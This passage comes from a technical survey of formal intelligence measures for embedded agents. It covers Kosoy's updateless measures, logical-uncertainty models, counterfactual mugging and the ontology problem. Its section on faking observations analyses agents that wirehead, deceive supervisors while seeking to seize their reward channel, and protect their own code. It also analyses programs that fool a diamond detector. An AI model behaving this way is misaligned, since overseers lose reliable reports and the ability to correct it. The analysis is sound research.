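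Two predictors estimate U. Both know R and η, and both must answer within T steps, but only the second also learns which program the agent has. Each is the most accurate predictor of its kind, judged by average squared error. Surviving copies of the post lack the formulas, and this is a reconstruction from the description in words:

- U_T minimises E[(U_T(R, η) − U)²].
- U*_T minimises E[(U*_T(R, η, q(υ_t)) − U)²].
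- The gain from knowing the program is u(Q, T) = E[U*_T(R, η, Q) − U_T(R, η) | q(υ_t) = Q].

In the earlier version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxers average 0.891, two-boxers average 0.059, and half of all universes produce each. Suppose that computing which program a universe produces takes a million steps, and computing how a given program fares takes a thousand. With fewer than a thousand steps, neither predictor can compute how a program fares, so both output the overall average of 0.475. With more than a million steps, the first predictor can compute the program, so giving the program to the second adds nothing. The gain is zero in both cases. In between, the second predictor outputs 0.891 for a one-boxer while the first still outputs 0.475, a gain of 0.416.

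Kosoy writes T* for the running time at which the gain peaks. For a two-boxer, the gain in the middle range is −0.416, so in this reconstruction we take the gain with the largest absolute value. Otherwise the peak would be zero, at running times where the program makes no difference. A predictor limited to T* steps can compute what a program would do, but not whether the universe will produce it. We can therefore give the predictor a false answer Q′, and it will estimate the consequences without detecting the contradiction.

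Kosoy thought it made little sense to compare gains between programs, which is a reason not to use the size of the gain as an intelligence score. The gain depends on how surprising the program is as well as on how good it is. In the unicorn example, ordinary world A almost always produces the capable program Q1, so the first predictor already gives Q1 a high probability there, and the gain from being told is only about 0.0005.

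Kosoy instead used the predictors to define a best agent. Q is maximally intelligent if, among the universes that produce Q, no other program would get a higher estimate at running time T*. Q2, the inert program from the unicorn world, fails this test. About 91% of the universes that produce it contain unicorns, but replacing it with Q1 would still raise the estimate there from 0.828 to 0.873. Q1 and the one-boxer pass. The sonar-equipped robot that prepares for the sea also passes, because 98.5% of the universes that produce it are sea worlds.

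This definition handles all three cases, but it does not rank programs that fall short of the best. Kosoy also left open whether a best agent always exists. With only two candidate programs, there may be none. Suppose world A produces Q1 90% of the time but rewards only Q2, world B produces Q2 80% of the time but rewards only Q1, and both worlds are equally likely. Q2 would do better in the universes that produce Q1, because 82% of them are A, and Q1 would do better in the universes that produce Q2, because 89% of them are B. There can also be more than one best agent. A robot that has no sonar driver and prepares for the desert is a best agent when judged by the universes that produce it, and so is the sonar-equipped robot when judged by the universes that produce that one.

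### Tossing a coin for every sentence

By February 2014 Kosoy considered this attempt unsatisfactory. In *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* she replaced the time limit with an explicit model of logical uncertainty. She thought the model was new until she found that Benja Fallenstein had already proposed essentially the same one.

The model starts from a formal system F, such as a set of axioms for arithmetic. A fair coin toss labels each sentence of F true or false. If deriving a contradiction from these labels takes at most D symbols, the whole assignment is discarded and the tosses are repeated. Kosoy calls D the depth of analysis. The probability P_D(s) of a sentence *s* is the chance that *s* is labeled true in an assignment without such a contradiction.

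Suppose F has the axiom p→q (if p is true, then q is true). Of the four ways to assign truth values to p and q, the axiom excludes the one in which p is true and q is false. Three remain, and q is true in two of them, so q has probability 2/3. Given p, only one assignment is left and q has probability 1. The probability of p drops from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the axiom isn't evidence against p in any ordinary sense.

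As D increases, every sentence that F can prove eventually reaches probability 1, and every sentence it can refute eventually reaches 0. Sentences longer than D stay at 1/2, because no contradiction of at most D symbols can contain them. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a common approach that uses a finite set of sentences or rules and assumes full knowledge of their consequences. Fallenstein's model resembles this, since only finitely many sentences can appear in a contradiction at any given depth.

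To estimate a number between 0 and 1, such as a utility, Kosoy asks about its binary digits. The estimate is

E_D(X) = Σ 2^(−k) · P_D("the k-th digit of X is 1").

If only the first three binary digits are provable and they are 1, 0 and 1, they contribute 0.625. The remaining digits would add 0.125 if they were all 1, so with a probability of 1/2 each they add 0.0625, for an estimate of 0.6875. A reader asked why Kosoy didn't multiply every possible value by its probability and add up the results. She answered that a sentence stating an exact value can be arbitrarily long, and all the long ones would have probability 1/2, so the sum would diverge.

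### Stopping before the answer is known

Kosoy values an algorithm A's decision *c* by supposing that the sentence "A produces c" is true and estimating the utility. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* explains why such suppositions are awkward. We can imagine that a coin landed tails when it actually landed heads, but it is hard to imagine different mathematical facts. In logic, a false supposition implies everything, so once F has refuted "A produces c", it can prove both that *c* would lead to paradise and that it would lead to disaster.

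Kosoy's solution is to use the greatest depth at which "A produces c" still has some probability. In a simple Newcomb's problem, F quickly proves that taking one box yields 0.9 and taking both yields 0.05, because the predictor runs the same algorithm as A. F needs a much longer proof to determine A's choice. At the depth where F has proved the payoffs but not the choice, one-boxing therefore has the higher value.

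The intelligence measure applies this to the choice of a program. For each hypothesis H, let Y(H) be the history it computes, and let Q(Y(H)) be the program in the machine's memory in that history. The score of a program Q₀ is

I(Q₀) = E_QS[E_max(U(Y(H)) | "Q(Y(H)) = Q₀" is true)].

The outer average uses the quasi-Solomonoff weights of the hypotheses, and "max" is the greatest allowed depth. The weights are the same for every program, as in the causal measure. But we suppose that the universe itself computes Q₀, and we don't overwrite the memory at step *t*, so predictions made before *t* can change too. The table assumes that the relevant consequences have short proofs and that the predictor in Newcomb's problem acts before step *t*.

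| Program | Evidential | Causal | Updateless (February 2014) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capable Q1 | 0.600 | 0.603 | 0.603 |
| Inert Q2 | 0.828 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| One-boxer | 0.891 | 0.45 | 0.891 |
| Two-boxer | 0.059 | 0.50 | 0.059 |
| Sonar, prepares for sea | 0.985 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sonar, prepares for desert | 0.015 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The measure agrees with the causal one about unicorns and with the evidential one about Newcomb's problem, as Kosoy wanted. However, the robot still can't infer from its sonar driver that it is in a sea world. Under the causal measure, it could at least learn this from a blueprint that matched its own code. Under this measure it can't, because if we suppose that a desert world produced this robot, we must also suppose that it produced the blueprint. This is more consistent, since neither the design nor its copy now gives the robot any information about the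 world. An updateless theorist would add that whoever chooses the program is choosing for both worlds, and the desert world is more probable.

One reader asked whether stopping just before F settles the decision would cause new problems, and Kosoy replied that it gives the right answer in simple examples. But it can give a poor program a middling score when the proofs have different lengths. Suppose F can prove in 1,000 symbols that H does not produce Q₀, but needs 10,000 to prove that Q₀ would earn only 0.1 there. The evaluator has to stop at a depth of 999, where the digits of the utility are still as uncertain as coin tosses, so Q₀ scores about 0.5 in H instead of 0.1.

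### Counterfactual mugging

In the counterfactual mugging problem, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that has seen the coin land tails can only lose by paying. But a program that pays averages 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 over both outcomes, while one that refuses averages $0.

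If Omega tosses the coin and makes its prediction after the program is in place, even the causal measure scores programs higher if they pay, because it evaluates the whole program before the coin lands. The updateless measure also does so when Omega has already acted. Kosoy added that this holds only if everything else is equal, because a program's computations take time and have side effects. For the same reason, her measure has no top scorer that can be described as simply as AIXI.

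The measure fails on another version of the problem. If the coin lands heads, nobody builds the agent. Omega then calculates whether the agent would have paid on tails and, if so, spends $10,000 on something the agent would value. The innate model assumes that the agent exists, so a universe without the agent contradicts it at once and has no weight. Only the tails universe counts, so paying scores −100 dollars. Kosoy thought one might construct an innate model in which the agent may or may not exist. A quantum innate model would also help in some cases, because a single quantum state can include branches in which nobody built the agent.

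### Do the probabilities settle down?

Kosoy was not sure that P_D(s) approaches a limit for sentences that F can neither prove nor refute. She guessed that if F can prove every instance of a generalisation but not the generalisation itself, the probability of the generalisation should still approach 1. A small calculation suggests otherwise. Take a generalisation and its first ten instances. If the generalisation is true, all ten are true. If it is false, the ten can have any of 1,024 combinations of truth values, including all true, because the first counterexample may come later. The generalisation is true in one of these 1,025 assignments. Proving all ten instances leaves two assignments, which raises its probability only to 1/2.

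A commenter who had proposed a rival model cited Will Sawin's result that if probabilities converge, and the probability of every true sentence of the form "for all n, P(n)", with P checkable, approaches 1, then the probabilities of some true sentences of the form "for every n there is an m" approach 0. The commenter also doubted that Fallenstein's probabilities converge at all. Suppose an undecidable sentence X has probability 1/2, and let Y be a new sentence. The set {Y, Y→X, not-X} is contradictory. Excluding it removes a quarter of the assignments in which X is false, which raises the probability of X to 0.5/0.875 ≈ 0.57. Because there is always another Y, the probability of X can never settle at 1/2.

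The reply was that {Y, Y→not-X, X} is also contradictory, and excluding it brings the probability of X back to 1/2. But this second contradiction takes one more symbol to write, so the evaluator reaches it slightly later. If the evaluator has excluded the first contradiction for ten unrelated sentences Y but not yet the second, the probability of X temporarily rises to about 0.95. An approximate symmetry is therefore not enough to show that the probabilities converge.

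Other models avoid the difficulty by considering short sentences first. Jeremy Hahn describes one by Abram Demski, which draws sentences at random with probabilities proportional to 2^(−length). Another commenter suggested going through the sentences in order of length, tossing a coin for each, and reversing the result for the latest sentence involved whenever a contradiction appears. Every sentence eventually settles, because only contradictions with earlier sentences can reverse it.

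Kosoy answered that her measure doesn't need convergence if the utility function is computable. F can eventually decide each digit of the utility for any program that a universe actually produces, and the evaluator stops at a finite depth for any other program. This protects the measure from undecidable sentences, but the measure still depends on probabilities at finite depths, where the choice of notation can matter.

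### Can a program trust its own proofs?

A more persistent objection was that the measure does not solve the problem of self-trust. Suppose an agent that acts only on what it can prove in F wants to build a successor that does the same. To approve the successor, it has to believe that whatever the successor proves is true. But a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own soundness. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but if every generation has to use a weaker system than the last, self-improvement will eventually stop.

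Kosoy accepted the objection. She said the problem reappears in the choice of F, because the agent may not be able to use all of F's power in its own reasoning. She later worked on this problem in *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, where "tiling" means an agent can keep producing successors of the same kind. She said she wanted methods that work for expected utility, as her measure requires, and not just for agents that aim for a good enough result.

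The objection affects the agent more than the evaluator. When a universe actually produces a program, F can simulate the outcome and calculate its utility without a general proof that the program is trustworthy. At a finite depth, though, the simulation may be too long, and such a proof may be the only short way to show that the program does well. If F cannot supply that proof, the measure may underrate the program.

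### Why Kosoy replaced the measure

About two weeks later, Kosoy gave four reasons for abandoning the February measure. First, nobody knew how to choose the timescale *t*. Second, the innate model amounted to a partial update, which an updateless measure should not need. The third reason was the version of counterfactual mugging in which the agent doesn't exist in the other universe, along with similar cases of acausal trade, where agents that can't communicate cooperate by reasoning about each other.

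Her fourth reason concerned an agent that discovers a small violation of the innate model very early. Such an agent "loses all ground for trusting its own mind", and is in the position of a Boltzmann brain. The February formula counts a hypothesis's agreement with the innate model only up to their first disagreement. Suppose two hypotheses both disagree with the model at step 2. Under the first, which is 60 bits long, the machine works perfectly apart from that deviation. Under the second, which is 40 bits long, the machine's memory turns to nonsense from then on. Both get the same factor for agreement, so the shorter one is 2^20 (about a million) times as probable.

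A detailed innate model makes this more likely. Kosoy's example is a model that describes the agent as a human brain down to particle physics. If the agent finds out that it is a computer simulation accurate only down to molecules, the model has been wrong from the start. The simulation may work very well, but the measure no longer gives the agent any reason to rely on it.

### An ideal machine and a physical world

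Kosoy's March 2014 measure uses two universes. In one, the agent's machine always works as designed. The other is the physical universe, where anvils fall and where the utility is counted. The formula is

I_U(q) = E_T[E_D[E_L[U(Y(D)) | Q(X(T)) = q]] | N].

Kosoy reuses several letters here. T and D are now programs, and no longer a running time and a depth.

The program T computes X, the history of the ideal machine. We draw T from the Solomonoff distribution and keep T only if X obeys the innate model N at every step. Q(X(T)) is the program loaded into the ideal machine at the start, and *q* is the program we want to score.

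The program D computes Y, the history of the physical universe. We draw D from the plain Solomonoff distribution and don't require Y to obey N or even contain the machine. The utility function U must now give a value between 0 and 1 to the history of every possible universe.

The remaining term, E_L, connects the two. Kosoy supposes that the ideal machine holds *q* and asks what this implies about the utility in Y. For each binary digit of the utility, she considers a random string of bits that encodes a proof, either that the supposition makes the digit 1 or that it makes the digit 0. The probability of a 1 is the probability that the proof is of the first kind. If there is one proof of each kind, 20 bits long for a 1 and 23 bits long for a 0, the first is eight times as likely, so the probability of a 1 is 8/9. If the supposition is false, proofs of both kinds exist, but shorter proofs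 count for more. This replaces the rule about stopping in time.

Nothing physical passes between the universes, so the ideal machine's program matters only if T resembles the process that creates real copies of the agent. For example, a programmer in Y might find the agent's code by a long search that T also performs. If the search yields *q* in one universe, it also yields *q* in the other. But if T only stores a fixed string, we learn nothing about the programmer by supposing that the string is *q*.

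In the Newcomb example, if T performs the search with probability 0.2 and stores a fixed string with probability 0.8, the one-boxer scores 0.2 × 0.891 + 0.8 × 0.475 ≈ 0.56 and the two-boxer scores about 0.39. The gap is a fifth of what it was, but the ranking is the same.

Universes without the agent add the same amount to every program's score, so they don't change which program is best. Suppose 90% of the weight goes to universes where no copy of the agent exists and the utility is always 0.3. In the other 10%, a careful program gets 0.8 and one that drops an anvil on itself gets 0.2. Their overall scores are 0.35 and 0.29, and 0.27 of each comes from the universes without the agent. Which program is best therefore depends only on the universes where the choice of program makes a difference, and we don't have to assume that the physical machine works.

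This deals with all four of Kosoy's reasons. The parameter *t* disappears, and the measure doesn't update the weights of the physical universes. Omega's payment counts even in a universe where nobody built the agent, as long as Omega's calculation depends on the same facts as T. A violation of N in the physical universe is just another fact about that universe, so it doesn't undermine everything the agent has worked out.

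The logical connection can also link the choice of program to events that nobody would say it caused. Suppose T takes the agent's code from certain digits of π. If T output a different program, those digits would have to be different. Any lottery in Y that uses the same digits would then have different winners. Short proofs may keep such effects small, but Kosoy gave no theorem showing this.

### Does the duality disappear or move?

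Kosoy acknowledged that the agent is Cartesian in the ideal universe. No anvil can break the machine there, and N specifies in advance what counts as its memory and inputs. But the measure solves the duality problem in the sense that the score comes from the physical universe, where anvils can destroy every copy of the agent, so a careless program loses points.

N now defines the boundary between the agent and the world. The measure starts with a machine that someone has specified and relies on short proofs to connect that machine to its physical copies. It doesn't discover which parts of the physical universe are the agent. An inaccurate N does less harm than before, because the physical universe need not conform to it. But if N describes a machine that nothing physical resembles, the connection fails and every program gets about the same score.

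Kosoy described a further problem with the prior over ideal universes in *Agents with Cartesian childhood and Physicalist adulthood*. She was willing to treat the prior over physical universes as part of the agent's preferences. But the prior over ideal universes determines where in the physical universes the agent appears, so a biased prior can favour places inhabited by Snarks, the creatures that reward code made of zeros and eat every other robot.

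To fix this, she divided the hardware into two machines. A "child" machine receives the inputs but has no outputs, and it writes a program into a special memory. The human operator chooses when that program is copied into an "adult" machine, which can act. The revised formula supposes only that the special memory contains what the child's program would have written, given its inputs, not that the child's program was ever loaded, so Snarks that inspect the child's code don't affect its score.

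Suppose Snarks have 99% of the weight and ordinary worlds 1%. With a single machine, the code of zeros earns 1 among Snarks and 0 elsewhere, so it scores 0.99. A capable program that earns 0 among Snarks and 0.8 elsewhere scores 0.008. With two machines, a child can look for Snarks first, then write zeros if it finds them and the capable program if it doesn't. That child scores 0.998, while one that always writes zeros still scores 0.99. The more intelligent program now ranks first, but only if the child can detect the Snarks during childhood. Kosoy wanted a theorem to show in what sense the new measure depends only weakly on the reference machine.

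The remedy also brings back some of the duality, because the measure ignores the heat the child's computations produce and assumes that nothing breaks the child before it finishes. Kosoy then found that limits on logical reasoning introduce another bias, and proposed an earlier "fetus" stage to learn mathematics before any input arrives.

A reader asked Kosoy to do the full calculation for a fully specified device, such as a thermostat or a circuit that adds 32-bit numbers. She replied that this would be very complicated, since the Solomonoff probabilities are uncomputable and she wasn't sure anyone had found the right definition of the logical ones. She thought an artificial example with a computable set of worlds might be feasible, and said she would consider writing one.

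## How can a utility function refer to a world whose makeup is unknown?

Kosoy's March 2014 measure needs a utility function that assigns a value to the history of every possible universe. Someone who wants a robot to make diamonds would have to say what counts as a diamond even in universes whose physics is nothing like ours. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this problem by counting only rewards received through the agent's input channel. But people who build a robot usually care about what it does to the world, and its sensor readings are only evidence of that. The ontology problem arises because a utility function should refer to the world, and nobody knows in advance which terms will describe the world correctly.

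### Faking the observations

Soares imagines an agent that watches a video stream and earns a reward whenever smiling faces appear in it. A capable agent will probably put a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera and keep it there. The supervisors could penalize such attempts, but a sufficiently capable agent would keep them content while it looked for a way to take over the reward channel permanently. Easy substitutes for the intended goal can also be hard to foresee. Soares cites a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, in which a genetic search meant to design an oscillating circuit instead produced a radio that amplified signals from nearby computers.

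*Response to: Universal agents and utility functions* points out that an agent whose reward is replaced with some other function of its observations still can't optimize any part of the world that it doesn't observe.

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) represents the temptation with a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a small program *d* to the box. If the world produces observation *o*, the agent receives *d*(*o*). At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to produce any observation. Ring and Orseau consider four agents, all built like AIXI but with different utility functions.

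| Agent | Source of utility | Does it use the box? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement-learning | Rewards received | Yes, to set every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to fake those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently |

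Let *P* be the reinforcement-learning agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ its expected reward per step if it leaves an existing box alone. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most *P*·r̄ + (1 − *P*), even if every world without a box gives the full reward. The agent will therefore use the box whenever *P* exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and possibly at lower values. This threshold is 2/3 for r̄ = 0.5 and about 0.91 for r̄ = 0.9.

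The goal-seeking agent can need much less evidence. Its utility halves with each step of delay, so if three fake observations would satisfy the goal and reaching it without the box takes ten steps, the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1/128. It also stops seeing the world, since its fake observations replace the real ones. The reinforcement-learning agent has to fake only the reward and can keep observing the world.

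This matters when the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that, under some simplifying conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. The box already supplies perfect rewards, so only a change to the agent's code can lower them. An embedded measure that counts observed rewards would therefore give the highest score to a program that fakes its rewards and protects its code.

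The knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone because fake observations teach it nothing about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But it avoids the problem only because its goal is information, so if someone wanted it to make diamonds, it would just study them along with everything else.

### When a better model replaces the old one

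The obvious alternative is to define utility on the agent's model of the world. An agent that has put a photograph of a smile in front of its camera can infer from its model that nobody is smiling. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends this as the natural way to avoid wireheading, in which an agent stimulates its own reward signal. It acknowledges that the agent then needs an accurate model, but argues that an inaccurate one causes simpler failures anyway, such as a person getting shot because they mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

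That reply covers mistakes about which familiar object is on the table. A different difficulty arises when the agent's model improves so much that it no longer contains the familiar objects. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that believes in classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function refers to temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and its utility function would then no longer refer to anything in the model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

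His solution is to translate the utility function. He considers models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces an observation. For each action *x*, a matrix T^x holds the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix A holds the probabilities of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. A map φ turns each new state *s* into a probability distribution over old states *s′*, and the new utility is the average

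U₁(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) · U₀(s′).

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a map ψ in the other direction and asks how well each model can simulate the other. Translating a new state into the old model, applying an action there and translating the result back should give the same probabilities as applying the action in the new model. The two models should also predict the same observations. He picks the φ and ψ that minimize

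Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the second set of probabilities approximates the first and is zero if the two sets are identical. The observation terms follow de Blanc's prose explanation because his printed formula multiplies matrices of incompatible sizes.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc searched for the best maps from random starting points, and the best of ten runs gave the matches below. The last column is an added illustration that gives the four old squares utilities of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.

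| New square | Matching old square | Utility, right end only | Utility, graded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The agent still prefers to be at the right end of the corridor, as it should. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models. It does not cover continuous models, time steps of different sizes or new sensors. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) argues that the problem is a family of problems that need different methods, and that changes in a model's granularity form one broad group. Adding a square to a corridor is a much milder change than moving from atoms to quantum states.

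The method also fails when two states behave alike. Suppose a sealed vault contains either a diamond or glass, and no action or observation ever reveals which. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the models' structure, not on the states' names. Matching "diamond" with "glass" therefore scores zero, the best possible score, and so does matching "diamond" with "diamond". If the agent wanted the vault to contain a diamond, the method gives no reason to prefer the map that preserves this goal.

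### Finding a diamond inside a program

Soares considers a score that seems easy to define, in which the agent gets credit for every carbon atom bound to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. In Legg and Hutter's framework, however, the history of an environment consists of a program and a record of observations and actions. Counting the carbon atoms requires first finding them in the program's workings, a problem Soares calls ontology identification.

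Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates two sources of difficulty. We may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, because unknown particles could underlie quarks. Even if we knew exactly, we might not know how the agent's model represents diamonds. De Blanc could compare his agent's two models state by state because both were written out, whereas AIXI sums over a huge number of programs that nobody has labeled.

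A commenter on *save the princess a tale of aixi and utility* raised a further objection to defining utility on environment programs. If the environment is at least as computationally complex as the agent, the agent's hypotheses may predict its observations well without any of them containing the true state of the environment. The agent would then calculate its utility from states other than the true one.

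Soares expects an accurate quantum model to contain something that corresponds to atoms, much as an atomic model contains something that corresponds to water. But the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases. In the discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant suggests leaving such cases unresolved, such as whether a diamond is still the same diamond after someone takes it apart and reassembles it molecule by molecule.

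An intelligence measure requires a utility for every history, so its utility function must resolve every edge case. Resolving them differently changes a program's score by at most the probability that they arise, which means by at most 0.01 if that probability is 1%. But the probability depends on the program. If the utility function wrongly counts some easily made material as diamond, a program that is good at maximizing utility will produce that material in bulk, and the edge case will become the normal one.

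### The innate model as a vocabulary

*Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* notes that the innate model provides the terms for the utility function in Kosoy's 2013 measures and her February 2014 one. Every hypothesis outputs states in the innate model's format, and utility is a function of those states. If the format includes the positions of carbon atoms, the utility function can count diamonds. Kosoy had already proposed solving the ontology problem this way in 2013, by putting whatever utility should depend on into the model.

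This explains how a classical utility function could still apply in a quantum world. A quantum hypothesis includes a bridge that translates its history into the innate model's classical terms, and the utility function applies to that translation. Because each new theory comes with its own bridge, the agent can change its theory of physics without a crisis and keep the same utility function.

Quantum mechanics gives probabilities for many classical histories, whereas a deterministic hypothesis outputs only one history. Kosoy therefore expected a dominant family of hypotheses that differ in the results of "quantum coin tosses". Writing down the results of ten fair tosses takes about ten extra bits, so each of the 1,024 possible histories gets about 1/1,024 of the family's weight. This matches the history's quantum probability, so the average utility over the family is approximately the expected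 utility under quantum mechanics.

The weakness is that utility can depend only on what the innate model describes. If it describes only the processor, the memory and the input register, the agent has the same reason to fake its inputs as before. If the programmer adds an entry for the number of diamonds in the world but no laws about diamonds, a hypothesis can put any number there. Suppose it takes 20 bits to copy the number from the agent's diamond detector, and 50 bits to count the actual diamonds. The two hypotheses predict the same inputs, so no evidence can favour either, and the copying hypothesis keeps about a billion times the weight of the counting one. A program would then score best by deceiving the detector.

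Laws about carbon atoms would exclude most hypotheses of the copying kind, since a false reading does not behave like a diamond. However, these laws come from the programmer's physics, and if they describe atoms in too much detail, they penalize the true hypothesis, just as specifying particle paths did. Soares similarly warns against presupposing present-day physics, because reality looked Newtonian to earlier scientists. The programmer needs laws detailed enough to identify diamonds and loose enough to be true, but Kosoy gives no general method for finding them.

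A crisis can still occur if the world stops fitting the format altogether, as when the agent in Kosoy's weak anvil problem discovers that it is mortal.

### A utility function for every sequence of numbers

In the March 2014 measure, the physical universe can be any computable sequence of natural numbers, so there is no shared format in which to state the utility function. Kosoy instead starts from a utility function for one reference universe and extends it to all the others. In her example, the agent cares about the Game of Life and wants as many gliders as possible, with later gliders counting exponentially less. The extension has four steps:

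1. Decode the sequence into a history of live and dead cells on a grid. Kosoy does not specify a rule, but one could write each number in binary and lay out its digits in a spiral, starting from the last digit.
2. Separate the lawful cells from the unlawful ones. In the Game of Life, a live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. A cell is unlawful at any step where its state breaks these rules.
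3. Apply the original utility function to the lawful cells, and value the unlawful ones by a separate rule. Kosoy suggests giving them no value, a fixed value per cell, or a fixed value per unit of the boundary between the lawful and unlawful regions. In the last two cases, later violations count less.
4. Add the two values.

For simplicity, suppose that utility depends on live cells instead of gliders, and that each lawful live cell at step *k* is worth 0.1 × 2^(−k). A sequence decodes to a grid that is empty at step 1, contains a glider at step 2, and obeys the rules from then on. A glider always has five live cells. The five at step 2 are unlawful because the rules never produce live cells from an empty grid. From step 3 onwards the glider is lawful and contributes 0.5 × (1/8 + 1/16 + …) = 0.125.

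If unlawful cells have no value, the universe is worth 0.125. If each carries a penalty of 0.04 × 2^(−k), the five penalties total 0.05 and the universe is worth 0.075. At 0.1 × 2^(−k), the penalties cancel the gain. At any higher penalty, the agent would prefer an empty grid to a glider that appeared by a miracle, and nothing in the measure determines which penalty is right.

Violations compare differently if we penalize the boundary of an unlawful region instead of the number of cells in it. If we treat each cell at each step as a cube in space and time, the five unlawful cells in the glider's appearance have 24 outer faces. A solid unlawful region ten cells wide, ten cells high and ten steps long has 1,000 cells but only 600 outer faces. Before discounting, this region is 200 times as bad as the glider's appearance if we count cells, and 25 times as bad if we count faces.

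Kosoy adds the two values so that the agent still takes universes with defects into account. If a single unlawful cell instead reduced the value of the whole universe to zero, the agent would ignore every universe with a defect and behave as if it were certain that the rules always hold. For example, one action might produce 0.2 in a flawless universe with probability 0.01, and another might produce 0.1 in a defective universe with probability 0.99. The agent would choose the first, with an expected value of 0.002. With addition, it chooses the second, with an expected value of 0.099. It can still strongly prefer that the rules hold if violations greatly reduce the total value.

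The measure requires a utility between 0 and 1, but costs can push the sum below 0, and a universe with more and more live cells can push it above 1. One could give each cell at each step a fixed weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, but the agent would then care more about some parts of the grid than others. Gliders cover several cells, so the utility function also needs a rule for a glider that is only partly in a lawful region.

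### How much does the decoding matter?

Suppose the chosen decoding reads the grid in a spiral, but some universe stores its Game of Life row by row. The decoding turns that universe into a jumble with few lawful gliders. However, the Solomonoff distribution also contains a universe whose program runs the same game and then rearranges the output into a spiral. If the rearrangement adds 15 bits to the program, this second universe has at least 1/32,768 of the original program's weight, however long or complicated the history is.

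An agent living on the grid could not tell which of the two universes it was in. If its program makes gliders in the first, it also makes them in the second, where they count toward the score. So every way of storing the game contributes to the score, with a weight that depends on the length of the translation. Kosoy compares this to novelist Greg Egan's "dust theory", in which a world exists wherever some pattern can encode it, except that here simpler encodings get more weight.

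Kosoy concludes that the utility function depends only weakly on the decoding. The effect is bounded but can still be large, as with the choice of reference machine. One history might have a short program if the universe stores it in rows, and another might have an equally short one if it is stored in a spiral. If translating between these decodings takes 15 bits in each direction, switching decodings can shift the odds between the two histories by a factor of 2^30, or about a billion. The bound also holds only if a translator between the decodings exists. A decoding could turn every sequence into the same grid full of gliders, so that all programs would get the same score. Someone still has to choose a reasonable decoding, because no translator could undo this.

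The translator idea also extends to diamonds. If the reference universe follows classical physics, a quantum universe decoded directly would break the classical laws almost everywhere, and the arbitrary rule for violations would determine nearly all of its value. But the distribution also includes universes that run the quantum program and then output a classical summary. The original utility function applies to the parts of that summary that obey the classical laws, just as it applied to translated histories under the innate model.

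De Blanc looks for a single best map between two models, whereas Kosoy's construction gives some weight to every translation a program can carry out. Shorter translations get more weight, whether or not they capture what the programmer meant. Suppose one translation labels some other crystal as diamond, but its output obeys the classical laws as well as the correct translation's does. If it is ten bits shorter, it gets 1,024 times the weight. No observation would correct this, because both translations start from the same physics. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel later allowed the description of physical states to vary between hypotheses and defined utility on computations instead.

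## How does an embedded agent treat its own actions as evidence?

The measures described so far score a whole program. A running program chooses an action at every step, and each choice can be evidence about the world, just as a program's existence could be evidence of unicorns. We also have to decide whether only the next action counts as evidence or the agent's plans for later steps count too.

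### Three values for the same action

Everitt and colleagues extend the evidential and causal rules from a single choice to an agent that acts repeatedly. The environment has a hidden state *s*, which may include facts about the agent that the agent can't observe, such as an infection that affects its behaviour. The agent's model μ gives *s* a prior probability and then generates the history step by step:

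μ(s, a₁e₁…a_te_t) = μ(s) · Π μ(a_i | s, earlier steps) · μ(e_i | s, earlier steps, a_i).

Here *a* is an action, *e* is a percept, and the product runs over the steps 1 to *t*. The factor for a_i is the probability the agent assigns to its own action, which Legg and Hutter's framework doesn't include. It has to be above zero for every action, because the agent couldn't work out what would follow from an action to which it assigned zero probability.

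Let *h* be the history so far and π the policy for the rest of the agent's fixed lifetime. The value of an action is

V(h, a) = Σ p(e) · [u(e) + V(hae, π(hae))],

where the sum runs over the possible next percepts and *u* is the utility of a percept. The three values differ only in the probability p(e):

- Action-evidential: μ(e | h, a).
- Policy-evidential: μ(e | h, a, and the agent follows π at every later step).
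- Causal: μ(e | h, do(a)).

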